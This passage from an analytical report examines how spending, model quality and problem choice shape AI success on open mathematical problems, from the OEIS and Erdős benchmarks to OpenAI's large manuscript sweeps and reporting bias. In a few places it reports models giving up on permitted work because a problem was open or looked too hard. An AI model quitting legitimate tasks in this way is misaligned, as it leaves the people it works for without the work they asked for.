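Adamczewski also recorded how much a model had spent when it resolved each conjecture, which shows roughly how many it would have resolved on a smaller budget. The share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. This is the log-linear scaling listed in the first section as one possible sign of a limit on search. It could arise because the conjectures differ enormously in difficulty. If about as many take $5 to $50 to resolve as take $50 to $500, and so on, each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same number.

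However, the cost of each additional success rises steeply. The table assumes that the success rate across all 492 conjectures starts at 30% at $50 and rises ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget, and that every failed attempt uses its full budget.

| Budget per conjecture | Extra conjectures resolved | Extra spending | Cost per extra conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised from $5 to $50 | 49 | $16,000 | $330 |
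| Raised from $50 to $500 | 49 | $140,000 | $2,900 |
| Raised from $500 to $5,000 | 49 | $1.2 million | $24,000 |

Adamczewski didn't test budgets above $200, so the last row is an extrapolation. The line can't continue indefinitely. It would reach 100% only at $500 million per conjecture, and a few of the conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

The best score in the paper is 44%, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached with $200 per conjecture. This score isn't directly comparable to the 30% at $50, because the two come from different models and the $200 test used a random subset of 100 conjectures. Treating them as points on one curve would imply a gain of 23 points per tenfold increase in budget. At ten points per tenfold, quadrupling the budget should add only six points. The older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored between 36% and 41% on the same 100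 conjectures at $200, depending on how Adamczewski set up the agent. With only 100 problems, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the newer models' lead is not firmly established.

The conjectures are real open problems, but most have probably had little attention. The encyclopedia's sequence entries for 47% of them have no links or references, and one contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%. A 30% hit rate on problems that hardly anybody has tried is weak evidence about success on problems that many people have tried and failed to solve.

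Some of the solutions combine known facts, while others are closer to brute force. The most expensive, at $130, combined known facts to prove a 2023 conjecture by Peter Bala that certain terms in a sequence of factorial ratios always leave the same remainder when divided by a power of a prime. The proof rewrites the terms with Legendre's duplication formula, an old identity for the gamma function, and then shows that the leftover factors cancel. A solution closer to brute force disproved Sun's 2013 conjecture that each term of one sequence stays below a certain bound. For $56, a model found and proved that the bound fails at the 550,172nd term. It did this by searching through numbers, using known results mainly to make the calculation manageable.

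### AlphaProof Nexus on the same conjectures

DeepMind had already tried the 492 conjectures with its own system, AlphaProof Nexus, and reported resolving 44 of them (9%), also at an average cost of about $10 per success. The team's reviewers checked the statements of all 44 and found no mistranslations, whereas Adamczewski didn't review the statements that his models resolved.

AlphaProof Nexus is much more elaborate than the loop Adamczewski used. It maintains a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still have gaps. Agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro pick a sketch and try to improve it, and they can send a single gap to AlphaProof. Other models rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system works more often on the high-ranked ones. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reports a run on 353 statements of problems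 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system resolved nine (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars per problem, and two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

Adamczewski's simple loop resolved more than three times as many of the OEIS conjectures, but its models were two to three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this doesn't show that the simple loop is the better design. Comparing the designs requires using the same model in both, as Moalla and colleagues did.

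In a simple loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, receives the compiler's errors after every edit and submits the file as a finished proof. If the checker rejects the file, another call to the model summarizes the attempt in notes, and the loop continues from the same file. On five of the Erdős problems, a single attempt with this loop succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. Full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 76% of the time, at $317 per success. On a sixth problem, Nexus succeeded in half of its attempts, while all sixteen attempts with the simple loop ended because Lean timed out. AlphaProof Nexus had already solved all of these problems, so the results show which design is cheaper but not how often either would solve a new problem.

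### An archive that made no difference

*OEIS Open* also directly tests whether the models lacked knowledge. Adamczewski ran three models on the subset of 100 conjectures, with and without an offline copy of 476,000 pure mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Access to the papers made no difference to the models' scores.

The obvious reading is that the models had the facts they needed but couldn't find the right way to combine them. If so, a larger archive wouldn't help, and money should go into longer or better-guided searches.

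But developers train these models on a large share of the world's published mathematics, probably including many of the same papers. If a model has already learned what is in the archive, giving it a copy adds nothing, even if its success depends on that knowledge. The experiment compared a model trained on a lot of mathematics with and without the archive, so it couldn't show what happens to a model trained on little. Testing that would require training models on different amounts of mathematics and giving them the same budget.

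Other explanations are more mundane. The archive may contain little that is relevant to sequences nobody has written about. Theorems in papers aren't written in Lean, so an agent that finds one has to prove it in Lean before using it. A test with 100 problems would miss a gain of two or three points.

A second experiment suggests that knowledge missing from Lean's library, Mathlib, can matter. *EUREKA*'s tests included 450 graduate-level theorems about random processes. The system proved 111 (97%) of the 114 that used only definitions from Mathlib or a shared file. The other 336 concern objects that Mathlib doesn't define, so their statements assume the properties of those objects. The system proved 243 (72%) of these.

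Ganguly and colleagues suspect that missing definitions explain most of the gap, although theorems about more advanced objects may also be harder. Success on this test levelled off at 79% as spending rose, which is what one would expect if the remaining failures came from missing definitions rather than too little search. The definitions exist in textbooks, but nobody has yet translated them into Lean.

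### Sixty-eight hard problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI released a harder test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that AI companies had produced the most impressive results in AI mathematics but had disclosed little about the experiments behind them. The mathematician Terence Tao had similarly complained in a lecture that year that "successes are announced and failures are not."

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses this by fixing the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. From the 652 still open, he chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting, requiring that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The result was 68 conjectures in Lean. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours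 and access to the archive of papers. None of the problems had a public solution when the models' training data ended. Epoch AI (2026) puts the latest cutoff of any model tested at June 2026.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74, about how complicated an infinite network can be if small changes would make each of its finite parts simple, for $218. It proved problem 126, about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set, for $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Sixty-eight attempts at $300 each cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per success.

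Adamczewski and Bloom then made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. In all, the model resolved five of the 68.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
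| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, and asks whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that it does not have to be. The next section discusses whether proofs like this contain new ideas or only rearrange old ones.

The five results cost more than $220,000 in total. Most of the money went to 56 other conjectures. The model completed 172 attempts at these, two to five for each, and none succeeded.

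### What the extra spending bought

The number of results rises from two to five, a factor of 2.5, as spending rises 11-fold from $20,000 to $220,000. If the success rate grows linearly with the logarithm of spending, it rises by about four percentage points for each tenfold increase, less than half the rate on the OEIS conjectures. Another 11-fold increase, to about $2.4 million, would then bring the total from five to eight. If the number of results instead grows as a power of spending, as in the cost law from *NOVA*, the same increase would bring the total to 12 or 13. Both laws fit the data equally well because there are only two points.

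There are several reasons to be cautious about both estimates. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the extra attempts as unsystematic. Budgets, agent setups and the number of attempts per problem varied, and crashes ended some runs early. The original run also cost more than $20,000, because OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra and the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. During that run the model also disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this from the official score because it was over the limit. At the real prices, the first run produced three results for about $37,000, and going from three to five took six times the money.

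The counts are also very small. The model solved problems 548 and 571 once each in three attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance, all three would fail 30% of the time, so the total could easily have been three or four. Likewise, the model may have had a reasonable chance of solving some of the 56 unsolved problems, so the 172 failed attempts don't show that those problems are out of its reach at this price.

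The table of successes suggests that the problems fall into quite different groups. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them every time it tried, three some of the time, and most never. For the first two, a single $300 attempt was enough, and further attempts only produced other arguments for the same result. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

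### Longer attempts or more of them

A budget can pay for one long attempt or several short ones. A long attempt keeps the lemmas it has proved but can get stuck on a bad idea, while a fresh attempt loses the lemmas but may start with a better idea. Moalla and colleagues compared the two on the five Erdős problems, this time counting the cost of failures. One long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138. Running three in parallel and stopping when one succeeded cost $202 to reach at least the same rate. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than any single attempt. The best split also varied from problem to problem, and they consider it hard to choose in advance.

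In *EUREKA*, when a run ended without a proof, a new conversation started from the saved file and notes. Across eight sets of problems, first attempts proved 83% of the entries, and restarts raised this to 94%. On 24 competition problems, including those from the 2025 and 2026 International Mathematical Olympiads, the first recorded runs solved five, and restarts brought the total to 22. The model did most of its long reasoning in the first third of a run, so Ganguly and colleagues suggest that restarting may prompt it to plan again, though they didn't test this.

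A larger budget helps only if the model keeps working. Moalla and colleagues found that models sometimes stopped because a problem was open or looked too hard. They wrote longer instructions that described the tools and told the model not to give up for those reasons. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with these instructions did better than six attempts with a one-line instruction, with every attempt limited to $150. A measured cost curve therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model and the problems.

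How much a larger budget helps also depends on how hard the problems are. *EUREKA* solved 64% of the Putnam problems with a budget of ten cents each and 80% with 18 cents. The gain was 16 points for less than double the budget, compared with three points on the OEIS conjectures. Putnam problems are well within the ability of current models, so the cost of solving most of them falls within a narrow range.

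### Better models compared with bigger budgets

Moalla and colleagues ran different models in the same loop and recorded success at every budget, so their results can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching. They used the 100 research problems of which AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepMind's later prover agent solved 66 of them with a $100 limit per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simple loop reached 66 with a $25 limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months later, needed less than $9.

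Raising Gemini's limit from $25 to $150 also increased the number of problems it solved from 66 to 73. That is about nine points per tenfold increase in budget, close to the rate on the OEIS conjectures. The newer model reached a given score at about a third of the older model's cost. At nine points per tenfold, that saving is worth four or five points, the same gain as spending nearly three times as much on the older model.

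The amount of search fell by more than the cost did. GPT-5.6 Sol costs 2.5 times as much per word of input or output as Gemini 3.1 Pro at its standard rate, so if the two models used the same mix of input and output, Sol needed about a seventh as much text to reach 66. In this report's terms, Sol's prior knowledge led it to a proof in far fewer steps. Some of that knowledge may be memorized, because these 100 problems have known solutions and a newer model may have read more of them.

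Thinking longer before each test has a similar effect. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 Putnam problems. It solved 89 at $20.63 each when set to reason briefly before each step, and 99 at $5.34 each when set to reason at length. With longer reasoning, it spent more on each step but submitted far fewer failed fragments to Lean. A count of tested candidates would miss this part of the search, because the model rejects most bad candidates before submitting them to Lean when it reasons at length.

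The gains look smaller on open problems. Moalla and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 targets from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean, and it settled eight (3.4%). The eight include variants of two Erdős problems, three conjectures from the OEIS and the existence of a particular quantum state shared among nine parties. Two of the eight were conjectures about networks, and the team had to correct their Lean statements first. AlphaProof Nexus had a similar success rate on its 353 Erdős statements, as did GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's 68, but the problems differ so much in difficulty that the similarity may be a coincidence.

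On Bloom's list, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no results with a $300 limit, and GPT-6 Astra produced two with the same limit. Spending 11 times as much on GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five. Nobody has published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with a much larger budget on the same list. At $3,000 per problem, that test would cost about $200,000 and would show whether a larger budget can make up for an older model on problems whose solutions no model has read.

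## Large sweeps of open mathematical problems

Epoch AI fixed its problems, budgets and checker before any model started work. Most of the celebrated AI results in mathematics came instead from a laboratory or a couple of enthusiasts who ran a model over a long list of problems and published what worked, without reporting how long the list was.

### Twenty-two million questions about equations

The Equational Theories Project, the sweep with the most complete count, made little use of language models. Terence Tao started it in September 2024 as an experiment in online collaboration with automatic tools. It studied magmas, which are sets with a single operation ∘ that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The whole numbers under addition are an example, and they obey laws such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x. The project took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and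 asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

The participants settled all of the implications and checked every answer in Lean. About 8.2 million are true and 13.9 million are false. Methods that take little compute settled nearly all of them. To refute an implication, a program needs only one magma that satisfies the first law and violates the second, and a set of three elements has just 19,683 possible operations. Each operation satisfies some laws and violates others, so a single one can refute many implications. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so a modest number of automatically found proofs establishes millions more true implications.

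Within about three weeks, fewer than a thousand implications were left, less than 0.005% of the total. Finishing those in Lean took until April 2025. Many were false but had no small counterexample, so participants had to build infinite magmas step by step, and some of their constructions were new. Simple automation had settled more than 99.99% of the implications, but that success rate would not have helped predict how long the rest would take.

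### Problems that were open only on a website

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, scattered his problems over more than a thousand papers. Some are easy and others are famous. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems. "Open" on his site means only that he and his contributors haven't come across a solution.

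In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. In fact the model had found solutions already in print. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it (Shein, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*).

The finds were still useful. A month later, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, presented the model's work on Erdős problems partly as literature search. They argue that GPT-5 matches concepts rather than words, so it can find a result that another field describes in different terms. Swanson had the same aim, but the output is different. A paper that already contains the solution isn't a combination in this report's sense, because the whole solution is in one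 place and was missing only from the website.

Hobbyists made the same mistake in good faith. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a GPT-5.2 proof of problem 333 as possibly the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes another case, problem 397, which had appeared as a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Barreto and Price solved problem 728 in January, and nobody could find an earlier proof, though Liu considers it a minor problem that was solved with known methods.

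Barreto and Price also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems to it as easier than they were. Bubeck and colleagues describe a similar effect in physics. GPT-5 Pro spent five minutes on an equation for waves around a rotating black hole and wrongly concluded that it had no interesting symmetries. After the researcher had it solve the version without a black hole, the model found the right symmetries in 18 minutes. The warm-up gave it no facts about black holes, which suggests that it already had the knowledge it needed at the first attempt but failed to use it.

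### Aletheia and the 700 conjectures

Google DeepMind went through Bloom's list more systematically. Its research agent Aletheia, built on a version of Gemini, writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. In January 2026 a team led by DeepMind reported running it on 700 problems that the site listed as open. A model first discarded most of the candidate solutions, and mathematicians then graded 200 of those that remained. They judged 13 (6.5%) to be meaningfully correct. Most of the others were wrong, and some were correct only because of a loophole in the problem's wording.

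The team addressed 13 problems. It first counted five new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. Quanta Magazine later reported four new and nine old, presumably because one more solution turned out not to be new.

Aletheia resolved 13 of 700 problems (1.9%), but nine of the 13 had already been solved, so its rate for new proofs is four in 700, or 0.6%. Even that rate is uncertain, because nobody knows how many of the 700 problems have solutions in forgotten papers. If 50 do, the system found nine of 50 published solutions and solved four of 650 open problems. Any correct proof that the automatic filter threw out also counts as a failure. The four new solutions are weak evidence of how the system would do on the harder problems, because the team concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty.

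The 6.5% hit rate applies to a different stage of the search, after one model had written the candidates and another had approved them. Mathematicians had to grade about 15 candidates for every meaningful one and 50 for every new solution. DeepMind's later system AlphaProof Nexus avoided that work by writing its proofs in Lean.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

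OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had found a counterexample. For infinitely many values of n, it gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. For 10^100 points, this means about 25 times as many pairs as points.

The construction extends Erdős's own. His grid consists of the Gaussian integers, which are complex numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Two points are at distance 1 if their difference has length 1. The number (3 + 4i)/5 has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5², so shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 gives each point 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4. Shrinking it by 65 (5 × 13) gives 36 neighbours, and shrinking it by 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17) gives 108. Each further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 triples the number, because such primes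 split into two factors among the Gaussian integers, as 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). But the primes keep getting larger, so the number of points needed to benefit from them grows rapidly.

OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with number fields of increasing degree, which are larger number systems that behave like grids in more dimensions. In a suitable series of fields, the same few primes split into more factors as the degree rises. The number of elements of length 1 then grows exponentially with the degree, while the shrinking factor stays fixed. Other properties of the fields weaken the construction as they grow, but Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of fields in which these properties grow slowly enough. The proof projects a bounded set of points from the high-dimensional grid onto the plane.

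*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, separates the proof's known ideas from its new ones. Other researchers had already used such towers to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings, and had counted elements of length 1 in a single fixed field. A counting trick in the proof resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields wasn't altogether new either. The new step was to let the degree of the field go to infinity, and the main novelty of the written proof is two lemmas that turn this into points in the plane. Alon and colleagues also simplified the argument, which they consider unnecessarily subtle in one place.

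This resembles Swanson's pattern in that two literatures had little contact and nobody had followed up the link between them. The deepest ingredient was about 60 years old. Most experts believed the conjecture, so they would have seen little point in a long search for a counterexample.

OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems but did not say how many there were, so the result has no hit rate. After verifying the first proof, OpenAI reran its models on this one problem and published a curve of success against test-time compute.

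Such a curve can show whether the original success was luck. Suppose a laboratory makes one attempt at each of 200 problems and solves two. If the model had a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, a second attempt at either solved problem would almost always fail. If the model was able to solve those two but not the other 198, a second attempt would usually succeed. But the laboratory picked the problem for the curve because the model had already solved it, so the curve can't show how many others the model would solve with a larger budget.

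Liu reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos independently found a slightly weaker disproof days later, which also suggests that the first was more than luck. But by then the field knew the conjecture was false, so a searcher could look only for a disproof.

### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, all with proofs in Lean. The results include better limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions, an example of a non-sofic group (an algebraic structure that finite ones can't approximate in a certain sense), new lower bounds on the work needed to compute a quantity called the permanent, and solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183.

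OpenAI put the cost of all the tokens used to find the solutions at about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Its wording makes this the total for all ten problems, an average of about $200 each, or about $400 at GPT-6 Astra's later prices. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gives $2,000 as the total, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, read the figure as up to $2,000 per problem.

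The cost also covers only the successes. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each, but he didn't say how many. If OpenAI spent $200 on each of 100 problems, the average cost per success was $2,000. If it tried 1,000, the average was $20,000, twice the cost per success for GPT-6 Astra in the first run of FrontierMath Erdős.

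As a rough control, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, a question about the volume of convex shapes. So the other four each had at least two solutions that nobody had found before. People also got Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that non-sofic groups exist, using the ordinary chat interfaces.

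Before August, apparently nobody had gotten these answers from models that could already give them. Some of the delay therefore came from the choice of problems, a kind of search that happens before a model starts. But Fable's 50% success rate is for ten problems chosen because Astra had solved them. On a list of major open problems that also included Astra's failures, Fable would presumably have done much worse. Alpöge also knew that all ten had solutions, which is a good reason to keep a model working.

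### Four thousand problems at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

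The obvious ratio is 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%. It is the best figure available for a sweep of this size, but it can't bear much weight as a rate of solved problems. A group can contain progress on a problem without solving it. One of the claimed results is a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker relative of the famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. (Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself six weeks later, in a directed effort on a single problem.)

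According to Liu, about half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them. Counting only verified manuscripts would lower the ratio to under 5% if they were spread evenly over the groups. Ordinary-language proofs matter here because a sweep produces so many failed attempts. If a model checked the attempts at the roughly 3,600 problems without a real result and wrongly accepted 3% of them, it would add more than 100 false results to the collection.

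Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after their release and revised another fourteen within days. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, which is a minimum for the share of bad manuscripts because it counts only errors noticed in the first days.

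In OSVerify, a proof checker by Liu and his collaborators, one agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. Running on GPT-6 Astra, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. These are case studies by people promoting their own tool, so they don't give an error rate for the whole release, and some of the mistakes may be easy to repair. But they show that a model can miss errors in its own work, as one would expect if the generator and the verifier have the same blind spots.

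Human readers can't check everything AI systems produce. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system wrote and checked and that "no human is going to read". Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. He feeds each one to a fresh chatbot for criticism until it looks workable, then relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who will check it.

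OpenAI's choice of problems is harder to correct for. The list of 4,000 reflects someone's view of which problems are worth asking, and possibly of which ones a model could solve, so a different list would give a different ratio. The three-hour average covers only the attempts that produced results. The total time for the whole run, including failed attempts, would at least show the time spent per success on this list.

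### Do the proofs only recombine known methods?

Many mathematicians think that AI proofs are clever combinations of existing ideas. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of open problems, describes even the most impressive AI contributions so far as applications of known techniques, and uses the phrase "a significant step forward" only for a system that develops new theory from nothing.

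The August results contain good examples. Astra's key step in the proof about non-sofic groups combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the result had stunned him until he examined it as he would a human's work. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own, which Miller called research misconduct. OpenAI also announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and later softened the wording.

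Henry Yuen, a theorist, worked for years on one of the ten problems, which asks whether the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. In 2016 he proved a slower decline. He found that Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past its limits with tricks that are probably known "in some collective fashion" to specialists in operator theory. GPT-5.5 hadn't made much progress when he gave it the problem a month earlier. After a first reading of Astra's proof, he couldn't say why anyone would have thought of the approach, or what else it might prove.

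The route Astra took to a non-sofic group was not available before 2019, because one of the two ideas it combines had not been published. For the next seven years both ideas were in print and specialists cared about the question, but nobody combined them until a model did so for roughly $200. This suggests that missing facts blocked the route until 2019 and a lack of search blocked it afterwards.

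Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thinks AI systems have an advantage partly because of their stamina. He said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that they can try all the known methods and can also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the unit distance conjecture. He contributed to the companion paper on unit distances and has since announced a move to OpenAI.

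Other experts credit the models with more than stamina. Arul Shankar, a number theorist in Toronto, wrote that the unit distance paper shows models "having original ingenious ideas". Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation if a person had written it. Andreas Thom, co-author of the 2019 paper behind the non-sofic group, called Astra's proof "creative and at the same time elementary", even though it uses his own idea.

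According to Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were forgotten and needed only small modifications of existing arguments. He sets apart a few famous ones: 90, the unit distance problem; 146, about how many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern; and 183, about how large a fully linked network can be if its links have k colours and no triangle has all its links in one colour. He judges a proof by whether it has taught mathematicians something about the problem. For unit distances, his answer was "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than people had suspected.

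How other mathematicians use a proof is a more objective test than how they describe it. By August, OpenAI had counted five papers that built on the unit distance result. One of them, by Bloom, Sawin and two others, used related techniques to disprove, for real numbers, another old conjecture of Erdős, which held that a set of numbers can't have both few distinct sums and few distinct products. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers. Thomas Wolf, who expects language models only to fill gaps between things people already know, suggested looking for connections between unrelated fields that become the basis of a new one. Five papers in under three months don't make a new field, but the connection has already been useful beyond the original problem.

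The October release's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be the best counterexample to the claim that such results merely recombine known facts. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some notoriously hard problems exactly. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is one expert's early judgement, but the proof has a Lean version, so its correctness doesn't depend on her.

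The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Every proof consists of steps that existing rules allow, so at a fine enough level all mathematics is recombination. Problems differ in how far apart the pieces are and how many of them a search has to join. A small change to a known argument needs a short search near the problem, while the unit distance proof needed a long one in an unpopular direction. If a search over steps the model already knows can also produce a new construction such as the one Moshkovitz describes, then the need for new ideas limits research less than Wolf supposed. But such successes have so far answered questions that people had already posed.

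### What the reports leave out

Tao complains that companies announce successes and not failures, but reports of AI results leave out other information too. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey has Tao among its senior authors, want each report to give the exact statement proved, the model and its tools, the proof environment, the intermediate files, the resources used, what people did to help, and the review history. The finished proof alone won't show whether a person steered the AI past every dead end.

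OpenAI's August release included the formal statements, Lean proofs, a price and the model's narration of its reasoning, and it acknowledged that people had helped prepare the manuscripts. Willison still wanted to see the prompts. To estimate a hit rate, readers would also need to know how OpenAI chose the problems, how many it tried, and how many attempts it made at each.

Without those numbers, published results give a very flattering picture. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution. These papers dealt with 717 named open problems and reported full resolutions of 510 (71%), 329 by proof of the conjecture and 181 by disproof. A language model assigned the labels from the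 authors' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics for the study.

A rate of 71% is nearly eight times that of OpenAI's October sweep and more than a hundred times Aletheia's rate of new solutions. The models and problems differ, but much of the gap must come from what people choose to write up, since mathematicians don't usually post a paper when a chatbot fails to solve an open problem.

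Fixing a short list of problems beforehand avoids this. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released a test called First Proof, made up of ten lemmas from their current research that they had proved but not published. Experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and most assessors accepted six solutions by Aletheia. A month earlier, Aletheia had found new solutions to 0.6% of the open problems it tried. The difference probably comes more from the problems than from any improvement in the system, since mathematicians had already proved every lemma.

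## Drug repurposing, from the cell screen to the patient

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. The check that counts is whether patients get better, and finding out can cost millions of dollars. Researchers looking for new uses for existing drugs therefore start with cheaper checks, each of which can give misleading results.

This kind of search, called drug repurposing, often follows Swanson's pattern. In 2016, a man named Michael had angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels. The standard treatments had failed, and doctors told him he had three months to live. His nephew David Fajgenbaum, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, searched the literature and found a little-noticed 2013 paper that reported unusually high levels of a protein called PD-L1 in several angiosarcoma patients. PD-L1 protects tumours from the immune system, and pembrolizumab, a drug that counters this,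 was already on the market for other cancers. Tests showed that Michael's tumour also had high PD-L1. He started taking pembrolizumab and was still free of cancer nine years later, according to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). US cancer guidelines now recommend the drug for angiosarcoma.

Fajgenbaum co-founded Every Cure, a nonprofit, in 2022 to run such searches for all drugs and all diseases at once. Its annual report describes the patients he saved but leaves out those for whom he searched and found nothing, so Michael's case doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

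*MATRIX*, a project page from ARPA-H, the US agency that funds Every Cure's search, counts roughly 3,000 approved drugs and 9,000 diseases without an approved treatment, or 27 million possible pairs. Every Cure uses broader lists of about 4,000 drugs and 18,000 diseases and puts the total at 75 million pairs. About 30% of approved drugs later gain at least one more approved use, mostly through luck, according to *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024).

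### What a cell screen measures

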